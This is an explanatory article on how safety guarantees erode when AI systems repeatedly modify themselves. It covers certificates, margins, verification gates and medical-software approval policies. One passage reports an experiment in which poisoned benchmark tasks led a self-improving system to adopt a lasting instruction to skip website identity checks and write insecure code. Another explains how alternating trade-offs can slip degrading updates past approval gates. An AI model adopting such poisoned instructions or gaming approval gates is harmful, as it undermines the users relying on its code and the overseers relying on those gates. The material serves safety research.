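# How safety guarantees erode when a system repeatedly modifies itself

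## What a certificate covers and how guarantees combine over generations

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a claim, backed by mathematical proof or statistical evidence, that the system will not do a specified bad thing. Engineers normally establish it for one fixed version. For instance, they might prove that a particular neural network never steers a particular robot into a wall. If the network then retrains itself, the proof is about the old version, which is no longer in use. How much of the guarantee carries over depends on what changed and on the kind of guarantee. One retraining may weaken it very little, but over hundreds of retrainings, small losses can add up until nothing remains of it. Under some conditions the total loss stays bounded, and under others there is no loss.

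Systems that modify themselves already exist. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems built around large language models that make lasting changes to their own prompts, memories, tools, workflows and model parameters, and in some cases to the procedure that produces the changes. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) also covers systems that generate training data or help improve the procedures for developing their successors. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edited its own harness, meaning the prompts, code, tools and memory around a language model, while the model stayed frozen. Over 80 rounds of editing, its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software-repair tasks, rose from 20% to 50%. The name refers to the Gödel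 machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical design for a program that may rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. Zhang and colleagues considered such proofs impossible to get in practice, so they tested each rewrite on coding tasks instead.

### The vocabulary, on a small robot

In the single-author preprint *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) simulated a robot that must cross a square arena without its centre entering any of three circular obstacles. A neural network with 240 adjustable parameters steers the robot, and the system tries to improve by proposing small random changes to those parameters. Suppose someone has certified the starting network.

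Each version of the network, from one accepted change to the next, is a *generation*. The *certified property* is the statement that someone has established about its behaviour: the robot stays out of the obstacles. The *certificate* is the proof or statistical evidence that this particular generation has the property. A *premise* is anything the certificate takes for granted, such as where the obstacles are, how the robot responds to a push, and which pairs of start and target points count. (Scrivens fixed 100 such pairs in advance, and "safe" in those experiments means safe on them.)

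The *incumbent* is the version of the system that is running, and the *candidate* is the modified version that might replace it. The *gate* is the procedure that accepts or rejects the candidate. A gate does not have to check safety. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps a new agent if its code compiles and it can still edit a codebase. *Re-certification* means establishing the certified property again for a new generation, with new evidence or a new margin.

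The *margin* is the distance between the system's certified behaviour and the nearest violation. For the robot, this is the closest it ever comes to the edge of an obstacle. Scrivens searched 5,000 random starting networks, and the best had a margin of 0.326 units in an arena 20 units across. The *Lipschitz constant* bounds how much an output can move per unit of change in an input or parameter, so it limits how fast a change can use up the margin. Scrivens estimated the constant at about 44.6 for this controller. If that estimate is right, a parameter change of length 0.001 shifts the robot's path by at most about 0.045 units.

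A certificate also needs to specify what it covers. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) separates a frozen checkpoint (one trained network) from the training procedure that produced it. Good evidence about the checkpoint does not certify the procedure, because retraining with exactly the same recipe can still produce a network about which nobody has shown anything.

### A lapsed certificate and an unsafe robot are different events

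A certificate can stop applying while the behaviour stays safe. In *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression*, Pham and Sun (2024) work with a network for airborne collision avoidance that scores five possible advisories and picks the highest. One certified property is that the network never advises "no conflict" for a certain range of inputs. The certificate lists a range for every neuron, and the ranges in each layer imply those in the next. At the last layer, the score for "no conflict" lies between −3.35 and 1.75, and the score for one of the turn advisories lies between 2.04 and 2.39. The turn always scores higher, so the network cannot pick "no conflict".

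Suppose that after retraining, the upper limit for "no conflict" is 2.10. The proof now fails, but there may still be no input in the range for which "no conflict" wins, because these ranges are over-approximations, wider than the ranges of values the network actually produces. The proof just no longer rules such an input out. Pham and Sun warn that verified properties are not guaranteed to hold after retraining, and that they probably fail if the network has forgotten much of its earlier training.

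A certificate can lapse with no change to the network either. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, study *barrier certificates*. A barrier certificate is a function B that assigns a number to every state of the system and meets three conditions:

- B is zero or less at every starting state.
- B is positive at every unsafe state.
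- From any safe state x, one step of the controller leads to a state x′ with B(x′) ≤ λB(x), where λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

A system that starts where B is at or below zero can then never reach a state where B is above zero, so it never enters the unsafe states. If a new obstacle is added to the arena, B may well be negative somewhere inside it, which would immediately break the second condition, even if the robot's path never takes it into the obstacle.

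The repair method that Lv and colleagues propose makes the same separation. It first looks for a new local certificate for the unchanged controller, and alters the controller only if that fails. When the first stage succeeds, the controller was already safe and lacked only a proof. On four benchmarks with five new obstacles, the full method restored a certificate every time, in tens of seconds on average.

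*Erosion* is the weakening or lapse of a guarantee over generations, whether or not behaviour has become unsafe. (Gong and colleagues use "safety-property erosion" more narrowly, for successive updates that weaken a constraint that used to hold reliably.) Behaviour can also become unsafe and stay unsafe, with or without a certificate. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system that edits both its task-solving agent and its own improvement procedure. Poisoned benchmark tasks led it to add a standing instruction to skip checking a website's identity. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark.

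### Robustness certificates, proofs and statistics

Much of the work on certifying neural networks concerns *robustness*. A robustness certificate for a classifier at an input x₀, with radius ε, proves that no input within distance ε of x₀ changes the decision. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) formulates this as minimising the difference between the network's score for the right answer and its score for another answer, over all inputs within the radius. If the minimum is positive for every other answer, the input is certified.

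For a linear classifier, which decides by the sign of w·x + b, the largest safe radius is exactly |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. With w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 4), that is 20/5 = 4. For deep networks, the exact problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case in reasonable time as networks grow. Many methods therefore compute only a lower bound on the true radius. When such a method fails to certify an input, the input may be fragile or the bound may be too loose.

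In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still call neural network verification an open problem. Each problem in their competition consists of a network, a property and a time limit, so retraining the network creates a new problem. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) describes ways to reuse the old proof when the change is small, which reduces the work of re-certification.

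Even a proof has premises that are easy to overlook. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) points out that the formula for the linear classifier is correct for ideal real numbers, but computers round. The competition organisers ran into the same problem when judging violations, because an input very close to the boundary can count as a violation or not depending on numerical details of how the network runs. So a network can violate a guarantee even when the proof is correct for ideal real numbers.

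The gap is bigger for self-modification, because a robustness radius covers changes to the *input*, while retraining changes the *parameters*. A network that tolerates a blurry image may not tolerate a small change to its weights. A certificate for parameter changes has to establish whether all nearby networks are safe, which is the question Scrivens takes up. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) presents cryptographic proofs that an update stayed within declared limits, and states that this "constrains how parameters change, not how the model behaves". Such a proof could supply a premise for a safety certificate, but someone still has to show how the size of the change relates to what the system does.

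Li and colleagues also distinguish deterministic from probabilistic verification. A deterministic method never certifies a fragile input if its premises hold, while a probabilistic method may do so with a small probability chosen in advance, such as 0.1%.

Testing gives a weaker, statistical guarantee. Suppose the robot completes 300 independent random runs without a collision. If its true collision rate were 1% or more, the chance of this result would be at most 0.99^300, about 4.9%, so the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. Unlike a deterministic proof, this claim still allows collisions in up to 1% of runs, and a robot with a higher collision rate would have up to a 5% chance of passing the same test. That 5% risk recurs with every generation re-certified this way.

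### Three ways that losses combine

Some properties lose nothing. An *invariant* holds at the start and every permitted change preserves it, so by induction it holds in every generation, and a thousand changes cost no more than one. In Scrivens's simulation the robot can push with a force of at most 5. That cap belongs to the simulated physics and is not among the 240 parameters, so no amount of retraining can raise it. (It also does not keep the robot out of the obstacles. Properties that are easy to make invariant are often not the ones that people most want.)

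A barrier certificate uses the same logic, but over the time steps of one controller instead of over generations of controllers. If it proves generation 1 "safe for all time", that guarantee holds however long generation 1 runs, but it doesn't extend to generation 2.

If the safety margin is 1.0 and each change may use up 0.02, the guarantee lasts 50 changes. These losses are worst-case figures, so the robot may still be far from any obstacle when the margin reaches zero, but the certificate no longer guarantees its safety. If the losses start at 0.02 and halve each time, they total 0.04, and a margin of 0.96 always remains. The total must be smaller than the margin, not just finite. Losses that start at 0.6 and halve each time add up to 1.2, and exhaust a margin of 1.0 at the third change. Shrinking losses can also have an infinite total. Losses of 0.02/n at the n-th change eventually use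 up any margin, although a margin of 1.0 would last about 3 × 10²¹ changes.

If each step carries an independent 1% risk, the survival probabilities multiply, so the chance of surviving 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37%. It falls below one half at step 69. Any constant risk above zero, however small, makes the chance of surviving forever zero. Wu and colleagues stress that failure is not inevitable just because every step carries some risk, since the risks can shrink. If the steps are independent and each risk is below 1, the probability of surviving forever is positive exactly when the risks have a finite sum. For a step with risk p, the survival chance 1 − p is at most e^(−p), so if the sum of the risks is infinite, the product of the survival chances is zero. If the sum is finite, only finitely many risks exceed one half, and the product over the remaining steps stays above zero because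 1 − p ≥ e^(−2p) for every p up to one half.

If the risk of failure at step n is 1%/n² and the steps are independent, the risks sum to about 1.6% and the chance of never failing is about 98.4%. With risks of 1%/n, the sum is infinite and the chance of never failing is zero, yet the chance of no failure in the first million steps is still about 87%. Infinite-horizon results can therefore differ greatly from practical ones. Even if the steps are not independent, the sum of the risks is an upper limit on the chance of any failure, which is why designers of gates work with an *error budget*, the total probability of a wrong acceptance allowed over the system's life.

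The finite-sum condition guarantees only a positive probability of safety, which may be small. If one step carries a 90% risk and every later step carries none, the risks have a finite sum, but the system has only a 10% chance of survival. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) at one point describes a system that meets the condition as "almost surely safe", but in mathematics that means safe with probability one, which the condition does not guarantee.

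### Risk per step is not the gate's error rate

A gate's *false acceptance rate*, written δ, is the probability that it accepts a change *given that the change is unsafe*. The risk of accepting an unsafe change on any one proposal is the share of proposals that are unsafe multiplied by δ. In the robot experiment, only about 19% of random changes to a safe controller left it safe, so about 81% were unsafe. A gate with a δ of 1% then has a risk of 0.81% per proposal, and its chance of getting through 100 proposals without accepting an unsafe change is about 44%. The same gate has a 99% chance with a more careful proposer, whose changes are unsafe only 1% of the time.

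Scrivens requires the δ's themselves to have a finite sum, which in effect treats every proposal as unsafe. This is cautious. If the δ's have a finite sum, so do the risks, but an infinite sum of δ's doesn't necessarily mean eventual failure, because the proposals may also be getting safer.

The figure changes again if we count generations instead of proposals, because a new generation begins only when the gate accepts a change. The *true acceptance rate* is the probability that the gate accepts a change given that the change is safe. Suppose it is 50% for the robot's gate. Then 0.81% of all proposals are unsafe changes that the gate accepts and 9.5% are safe changes that it accepts, so about 7.9% of accepted changes are unsafe. The chance that 100 accepted changes in a row are all safe is roughly 0.03%, whereas the same robot and gate had a 44% chance of accepting no unsafe change over 100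 proposals.

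## Robustness margins used up by successive parameter changes

Suppose someone has certified a network with parameters θ₀, and its behaviour stays a margin m away from the nearest violation. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of that behaviour in the parameters. A later generation with parameters θ then behaves within L·‖θ − θ₀‖ of the original. It keeps the certified property as long as this is less than m, which means as long as

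‖θ − θ₀‖ < m/L.

If each generation moves the parameters by at most ε, generation n lies at most nε from the start, because the direct distance can't exceed the total distance moved. The certificate therefore lasts about m/(Lε) generations. For Scrivens's robot, m/L is 0.326/44.6, or 0.0073, so the certificate covers seven steps of length 0.001. By the eighth, the robot's path could have shifted by 0.36, more than the margin of 0.326.

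L must hold everywhere within that distance of θ₀, since a constant measured only at θ₀ may be too small farther out. The bound depends on the system's distance from θ₀, not the total distance it has travelled. A system that keeps a copy of θ₀ can measure how far it is from θ₀, and if its changes partly cancel, the certificate lasts longer than m/(Lε) generations.

Robustness to input changes shrinks in the same way. Suppose a classifier scores the right answer 0.6 above the runner-up at an input x₀, and this gap changes by at most 2 per unit of change in the input. The gap then stays positive for every input within 0.6/2 = 0.3 of x₀. If each retraining can lower the gap by up to 0.05 anywhere in that neighbourhood, the certified radius after k retrainings is (0.6 − 0.05k)/2, which is 0.15 after six retrainings and zero after 12. The 0.05 limit has to hold across the whole neighbourhood,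 because a check only at x₀ would not reveal whether retraining might have made the gap more sensitive to the input. If the gap could change by 4 per unit instead of 2, the gap of 0.3 that remains at x₀ after six retrainings would give a radius of only 0.075.

These are worst cases, in which every change pushes the same way. Independent random changes with an average of zero partly cancel. When we expand the squared length of their sum, the cross terms average to zero, so the expected squared distance after n steps of length ε is nε² and the typical distance is ε√n. If each retraining raises or lowers the classifier's gap by 0.05 with equal probability, the typical shift after 12 generations is 0.17 instead of 0.6, and it takes 144 generations to reach 0.6. A careful designer would stop well before then, because the gap has about a 5% chance of reaching zero by generation 36 and about a 32%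 chance by generation 144. If the retraining continues indefinitely, the gap eventually reaches zero with probability one.

This cancellation is probably weaker in self-improving systems, because they choose changes that raise a score, and such changes tend to point in the same direction. In one run where Scrivens let the robot controller follow its performance gradient, the margin fell at each of nine successive measurements, from 0.357 to 0.050.

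### The ball verifier

Scrivens turns the bound into a gate called a ball verifier. It takes a certified controller θ₀ with margin m, sets r = m/L, and accepts a candidate exactly when its distance from θ₀ is less than r. If L is correct, the robot's path shifts by less than L·r = m, so the false acceptance rate is zero on the fixed set of start and target points. Scrivens presents this as a way around a limit, proved in the same papers, on gates that classify changes as safe or unsafe. On the robot, the check ran about 20,000 times faster than simulating the candidate.

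The acceptance rate depends on the size of the proposals and on the number of parameters d. If a proposal adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter, the squared length of the change divided by σ² follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. The gate therefore accepts with probability P(χ²_d < r²/σ²). (Scrivens treats this as the true acceptance rate, under the name "true positive rate". Strictly, we should also divide it by the share of proposals that are safe.)

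In high dimensions the length of such a change is nearly always close to σ√d, so the acceptance rate drops sharply once σ√d exceeds r. For the robot, with 240 parameters and a radius of 0.0073, the gate accepts about 95% of proposals at σ = 0.00044 and about 11% at σ = 0.00050. At σ = 0.01, the scale of the random changes in the main robot experiments, a typical proposal is 21 times too long. Scrivens reports an acceptance rate below one in a million at that scale, and the formula gives about 10⁻²⁶⁸. If the radius stays the same, the noise per parameter must shrink in proportion to 1/√d as the network grows.

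In the main test, the gate accepted 500 out of 500 proposals with σ = 0.00033, and none was unsafe. A typical change at that scale has length 0.0051. If each accepted change had been the starting point for the next, the controller would have left the ball within two or three steps. The result therefore makes sense only if every proposal was a separate change to the first network, θ₀, rather than to the last accepted one.

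The claim that a ball verifier allows unlimited improvement is based on Scrivens's measure of usefulness, which is the sum of the true acceptance rates over all proposals. For a fixed ball this sum grows forever, but every accepted network lies within r of θ₀, so its path differs from the original by less than 0.326 units however many changes the gate accepts. When Scrivens followed the performance gradient inside a single ball, the controller's score rose by about 3%, from 0.2287 to 0.2355, and the changes used up 95% of the radius.

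### Estimating the Lipschitz constant

The guarantee holds only if L is large enough. To estimate L for the robot, Scrivens tried 300 parameter changes, took the largest ratio of path shift to parameter change, and multiplied it by 2.5 as a precaution. The largest ratio in a sample may be lower than the true constant, and nobody knows in advance whether multiplying by 2.5 is enough to make up the difference.

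Random sampling is especially weak in high dimensions. If the behaviour is a linear function of d parameters, a random direction typically shows only 1/√d of the steepest slope, because almost all of the movement is in directions that don't affect the behaviour. Training, however, selects directions that do affect it.

The GPT-2 experiment in the theory paper shows how much this could matter. Scrivens fine-tuned the 124-million-parameter language model with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, here with 147,456 parameters. For a linear function, the slope found by a random probe shrinks with the square root of the number of parameters, which is 384 here, so the steepest of 100 probes would typically show about 1/142 of the true maximum slope. Scrivens multiplied the estimate by five, which would still leave it about 28 times too small. The real function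 is not linear, so these figures only indicate roughly how far off the method can be.

"Safe" in this experiment meant that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its value after fine-tuning. This has little to do with safety in the ordinary sense, since a model could learn to give dangerous instructions with no rise in perplexity. The perplexity after fine-tuning was 16.3, so the margin m was also about 16.3. With the estimated L of 0.168, the radius m/L is about 97, but Scrivens used a radius of 2.53, half the length of the parameter vector, "for meaningful demonstration".

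All 50 sampled changes inside this smaller ball were safe. Outside it, 8 of 100 were unsafe, all of them more than 1.5 radii from the centre. Scrivens takes this as confirmation that the boundary is meaningful, but it may be evidence against the constant L. An unsafe change raises perplexity by at least 16.3, which would take a distance of at least 97, or 38 radii, if L were 0.168. Any unsafe point closer than that would refute the estimate, and one at three radii would mean that the estimate is at least 13 times too small. Scrivens gives no upper limit for the distance of the eight unsafe points, so the published numbers don't show whether any of them is closer than 38 radii. Without a valid L, the evidence for the ball is the 50 safe samples, which support a claim, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 6% of changes drawn in this way are unsafe.

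For small controllers, Scrivens also calculated L analytically, and describes the zero false acceptance rate as unconditional up to 17,408 parameters. The analytical radius is much smaller than the one from sampling, at 0.0021 against 0.0262 with 240 parameters and 0.00003 against 0.0238 with 17,408. "Unconditional" may still be too strong. The method calculates how the robot's path responds to small parameter changes along one trajectory, which gives the slope at θ₀, but the printed derivation doesn't extend this to the rest of the ball.

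Scrivens derives a formula for the constant of each layer in a transformer, the architecture of most large language models. The formula gives a ball room for about 3.5 fine-tuning steps on a network with GPT-2's dimensions and 2.3 on one with the dimensions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. These figures also look optimistic, because later layers can amplify a change in an early layer, and the final check leaves this amplification out even though the derivation includes it. The published radii match a margin of 0.3 divided only by the number of layers and the constant per layer. If each of 27 later layers amplified a change in the first layer by 10%, the change would be 13 times larger at the output.

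### Ball chaining

A system that wants to go further than one ball allows needs a new certificate. Ball chaining, in Scrivens's companion paper, obtains one repeatedly:

1. Measure the margin of the current centre by simulation.
2. Estimate the Lipschitz constant there, multiply it by 2.5, and divide the margin by the result to get the radius.
3. Follow the performance gradient, accepting candidates that stay within the radius.
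4. Take the best accepted candidate, confirm by simulation that it is safe with a positive margin, and make it the new centre.

The system is re-certified at each new centre, so the first certificate doesn't have to cover later changes. The total movement can still be finite, because the radii may shrink quickly enough to have a finite sum.

On Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm whose controller has 496 parameters, the average reward rose by 4.31 over ten successive balls, with a standard deviation of 0.08 across five random seeds. The gate accepted no unsafe candidates, and the controller moved about 17 times the radius of the first ball. A controller counted as safe on this task if its average reward was at least −20, so raising the reward moved it further from the threshold by definition. In the run that Scrivens reports in detail, the margin grew from 2.88 to 5.61, and Scrivens comments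 that "improvement makes the system safer".

Scrivens then added obstacles to the arm's workspace, so that a higher reward no longer meant a larger margin. Over ten balls, the margin fell from 0.046 to 0.001 and the radius from 0.084 to 0.005. The reward stopped improving after the sixth ball. On one of the five seeds, the gate accepted six unsafe candidates in 400 checks, and the reported average of 1.4 per seed implies seven across all five. This could not have happened with a correct margin and a valid Lipschitz constant, so at least one of the estimates was wrong.

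In the largest test, Scrivens fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, by training 1.26 million LoRA parameters. Of 200 training steps, 158 stayed inside the current ball and needed no further check. The other 42 left it, and Scrivens tested each of those candidates on ten adversarial prompts. All 42 passed and became the centres of new balls. Scrivens reports no detected violations and a total displacement of 2.583, 234 times the radius of a single ball. L was estimated with a safety factor of five, not proved, and Scrivens says that the guarantee is conditional on the estimate.

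The figure of 234 is hard to interpret. If each new centre lay inside the previous ball, 42 transitions could cover at most 42 radii. Scrivens reports only one radius, so nothing suggests that the balls grew. Perhaps 234 is the length of a winding path, in which case the model may have ended near its starting point. Otherwise, most of the distance must come from the 42 steps that left the ball, and those steps were checked only with the ten prompts.

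The margin looks like a bigger problem. Scrivens set it to 1.0, apparently the share of prompts that the model handled safely. In a second run with 50 prompts, the model finished with 0.98, and Scrivens classed it as unsafe. A perfect score is therefore at most 0.02 from a violation, so the radius should be at least fifty times smaller. The share also changes in jumps, so it has no useful Lipschitz constant.

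In the second run, the stricter test rejected 20 of 49 candidates. Scrivens concludes that the zero false acceptance rate does not depend on which safety test is used. However, if every ball contains only safe models and the chain moves only to approved centres, it cannot end with an unsafe model, and this one did. Either a ball contained an unsafe model, or the run continued from a candidate that had failed the test.

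### Boxes of safe parameters

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) avoids the sampled constant by computing a bound for a whole region of parameters. It defines a *locally invariant domain* as a connected region around the current parameters in which every network meets a stated requirement, such as at least 90% accuracy on an earlier task. In the paper's experiments, the region is a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each parameter.

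To check a box, they use interval bound propagation, which carries ranges through the network instead of single numbers. For example, if an input of 2 is multiplied by a weight between 0.9 and 1.1, the result lies between 1.8 and 2.2. A second weight in the same range widens this to between 1.62 and 2.42. At the output, the method compares the lowest possible score for the right answer with the highest possible score for every other answer. If the right answer's score is higher, every network in the box classifies that example correctly. The share of examples that pass is therefore a lower bound on the accuracy of every network in the box. The check takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network normally.

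The method searches for a large box, because a box that contains only the current network is easy to certify but allows no parameter changes. The search alternates between widening the intervals and adjusting a penalty on boxes whose certified accuracy is too low. Accuracy changes in jumps, which gradient methods can't handle well, so the search instead uses the probability that the network assigns to the right answer. The final certificate uses accuracy itself.

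After each update, the system enforces the guarantee by moving any parameter that has left its interval back to the nearest end. If the interval is 0.42 to 0.55 and an update moves the parameter to 0.61, the system sets it to 0.55. This keeps the network inside the box whatever data or training method produced the update, so the guarantee doesn't erode. The drawback is that the network can only learn what some network inside the box can do.

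The accuracy figure comes from a finite sample, so it needs a correction. For 95% confidence with N held-out examples, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality and subtract √(ln 20/(2N)) from the accuracy. With 1,000 examples this is 3.9 percentage points, so a guarantee of 90% requires a certified accuracy of 93.9% on the sample. The examples must not have been used to train the network or choose the box. The algorithm printed in the paper for sequences of tasks uses the same dataset for both, so a strict guarantee would need a fresh sample.

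When the network learns several tasks in turn, each task has its own box, and later updates must stay in the intersection of all of them, so each interval can only stay the same or shrink. If the widths halved with every task, they would be about a thousandth of their original size after ten. The network could then hardly change, although the guarantees for all the earlier tasks would still hold. The algorithm stops if no network in the current intersection meets the requirement for the new task.

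A system that keeps some old data can avoid this by computing a new box around its current parameters that satisfies all the earlier requirements together. This is re-certification with a new margin, as in ball chaining. The experiments used 200 stored examples per task. At that sample size the correction is 8.7 points, so a guarantee of 90% would need a certified accuracy of 98.7%.

The main experiments split MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, into five tasks of two digits each. A small network trained inside the boxes was competitive with methods that try to prevent forgetting but give no guarantee. Accuracy depended heavily on which parameters the box left free. In a two-task version of the hardest setting, an ordinary box limited accuracy on the second task to 20%. Accuracy averaged 73% when the researchers used some data from the second task to choose 17.5% of the network's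 parameters to leave free and froze the rest. A system that doesn't know what it will learn next wouldn't have that data, and without it the best average was 39%.

Learning two digit tasks took 43 seconds, 13 of which were spent computing the box. Ordinary training took 16 seconds, and InterContiNet, an earlier method that also uses intervals, took 70.

Scaling up to deep networks is harder because the ranges become too wide. Suppose one uncertain weight raises two neurons by the same amount, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The uncertainty cancels in the real network, but interval arithmetic treats the two neurons as independent and adds their ranges. The early layers may therefore get intervals so narrow that they are effectively frozen. The language-model experiments, on hate speech and on sentiment in several languages, updated only a linear classifier on top of a frozen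 model. The certificates were non-trivial, but they cover the accuracy of that classifier, not changes to the language model.

### Reusing the old proof

Once a network has left its certified region, someone has to verify it again, but reusing the old proof can make this take less computation. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, by Ugare and colleagues, starts from a branch-and-bound proof. A branch-and-bound verifier first tries to bound the network's output for all permitted inputs. If the bound is too loose, it picks a neuron and considers separately the cases where that neuron is active and inactive. It keeps splitting until it has proved every case or found a real violation. The splits form a tree whose leaves together cover every possibility.

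The cases at the tips of the old tree also cover every possibility for any other network with the same architecture, because the splits refer to neurons and not to particular weights. The verifier can therefore start the new proof from those cases. In the paper's worked example, a proof from scratch needs nine bound calculations, and starting from the tips needs five. Removing a split that contributed little to the first proof reduces this to three. If the weights have changed by less than a fixed amount, the old cases are sure to pass again. After a larger change, the verifier may have to split some of them further.

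The verifier checks every case again with the new weights and doesn't assume the old network was safe, so the guarantee doesn't weaken from one generation to the next. An outdated tree only makes verification slower. The average speed-up was 2.4 times on image classifiers and 3.8 times on collision-avoidance networks, with a maximum of 43. The practical updates tested included quantization, which rounds the weights to fewer digits and may change a network much less than retraining on a new task does. Ugare and colleagues also point out that neural networks are harder to verify again after a change than ordinary programs, because a revision to a program often touches a small part of it, while most network updates change weights in one or many layers.

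*Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) had already described computing the possible outputs for an interval of weights and reusing the result until the weights leave the interval. Wider intervals tolerate more change but give looser bounds, the same trade-off as with locally invariant domains. If only the last layer changes, the verifier can keep its results for the earlier layers. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reuses old proofs that particular cases contain no violation. Its gains also depend on the size of the change, and much of the old work becomes useless when the network's behaviour is essentially different.

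Two papers from 2026 mostly deal with an easier problem, in which the network stays fixed and the questions about it vary. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* describes a verifier that stores combinations of neuron states it has ruled out, and gives conditions for safely reusing them in later questions about the same network. After retraining, a combination that was impossible with the old weights may be possible with the new ones.

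Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, study templates, which are ranges of values at an intermediate layer that a verifier has already proved safe. If a new question leads to values inside a template, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. The time saved, as a fraction of a full proof, is the share of questions that match a template multiplied by the share of layers skipped, minus the time spent making and checking templates. For example, suppose a seven-layer network has a template after the second layer, and making and checking templates takes 10% of the time of a full proof. Compared with using no templates, verification is about 1.9 times as fast if 80% of questions match, but about 3% slower if only 10% match. They found that match rates vary widely between networks and training methods. Their own tool, which drops templates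 when they are unlikely to help, was on average 1.13 times as fast as an existing template method.

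## Error probabilities that add up over repeated approvals

When a proof is infeasible, a gate has to rely on tests. Over many generations, this can go wrong either because the gate's standard allows a small loss each time or because the tests sometimes give the wrong answer.

Suppose a medical program detects 90% of the patients who have a disease (its *sensitivity*). The gate accepts any update whose sensitivity is at most one percentage point below the current version's. Ten updates that each lose one point will all pass and lower the sensitivity to 80%, even though every test gave the correct answer. Biostatisticians call this *bio-creep*. The term comes from clinical trials in which a new drug only has to be "non-inferior", meaning not much worse than the last one approved.

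False approvals accumulate even if the standard allows no loss. A test at the 5% level may accept a worthless update 5% of the time. Over 20 independent tests of worthless updates, the chance of at least one false approval is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Larger samples make the test more likely to accept good updates, but they don't reduce this figure if the level stays at 5%.

### Updates to medical software

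In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved only "locked" medical algorithms, which stay the same after approval, and reviewed updates separately. In a discussion paper that year, it proposed letting manufacturers submit a list of planned modifications and a protocol for checking them. Once the FDA had approved both, the manufacturer could release updates without further review. The proposal did not specify how such a protocol should work, and Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) tried to work this out in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*.

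In the simulation, a program classifies patients as ill or healthy and is scored on sensitivity and on *specificity*, the share of healthy patients it classifies correctly. An update is "acceptable" relative to an older model if neither score is more than five points lower and at least one is higher. A manufacturer can get around the second condition, which seems to guard against bio-creep, by alternating which score it improves. If one update loses 2.5 points of sensitivity and gains 1.25 of specificity, and the next does the reverse, each is acceptable relative to the model before it, but together they lower both scores by 1.25 points.

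Feng and colleagues compared six policies. One approves every update and another approves none. Two test each candidate at the 5% level, one against the first model and the other against the latest approved model. The last two, aACP-BAC and aACP-BABR, control the error rate and require a candidate to be acceptable relative to every model approved so far.

The table gives the average final sensitivity over 50 runs. In the first simulation, the alternating trick made the proposals steadily worse over 200 time steps. In the second, the proposals improved for 15 steps and then alternated between ten steps of decline and ten of improvement, for 100 steps in total.

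| Policy | Steadily worsening proposals | Improving, then alternating proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Approve everything | uninformative classifier | 71.1% |
| Test against the first model | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Test against the latest model | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| aACP-BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| aACP-BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% |

Testing against the latest model led to bio-creep, in which about nine updates together lowered performance by seven points. Testing against the first model prevents this, but allows the program to lose everything it has gained since. Testing against every approved model solves both problems. As long as the tests give correct answers and the patient population stays the same, neither score can be more than five points below its best approved value, so the tolerance no longer accumulates.

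aACP-BAC limits the expected number of bad approvals in a moving window. In the simulations, the significance levels of all the tests that count towards a 15-step window add up to at most 0.2. Once a test has left the window, the policy can use that test's share of the total for new tests. Over 200 steps, this still permits two or three bad approvals on average. An infinite window would limit the expected total over the program's whole life, but the policy could never reuse any test's share and would eventually have almost nothing left for new tests, a problem statisticians call "alpha-death".

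aACP-BABR instead limits the ratio of bad approvals to proven improvements. Each time a model is significantly better than the last benchmark, the policy earns more budget. This suits a manufacturer whose updates are often good, and it tolerates occasional drops.

Both policies approve good updates more slowly. In one simulation, the manufacturer retrained a model on a growing dataset for 40 steps. Final sensitivity was over 95% both when every update was approved and under aACP-BAC, but average sensitivity over the run was 92.2% when every update was approved and 82.5% under aACP-BAC, so patients would have used an inferior program for longer. In another simulation, each proposal was four points better than the latest approved model. Feng and colleagues write that the final models under aACP-BABR and under testing against the latest model differed by 4% on average, but their table gives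 80.2% for both. The averages over the whole run were 75.7% under aACP-BABR and 77.1% under testing against the latest model.

They conclude that no automatic policy they studied can both control errors indefinitely and approve good updates quickly. One option they suggest is a thorough review by human experts every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between.

### When the patients change

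These error rates assume a roughly constant population. Feng and colleagues also tested a setting in which the models' ranking kept changing, so a model that was worse on average looked better at times. In that setting, aACP-BAC ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for never updating.

Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, replaces the limit on bad approvals with a limit on average loss. The program may abstain from a prediction, which counts as a fixed loss. The method keeps a family of approval strategies, from cautious to optimistic, and gives more weight to strategies that would have done well on past data. A strategy can approve a model only if an upper estimate of the model's loss is below the loss for abstaining plus a margin.

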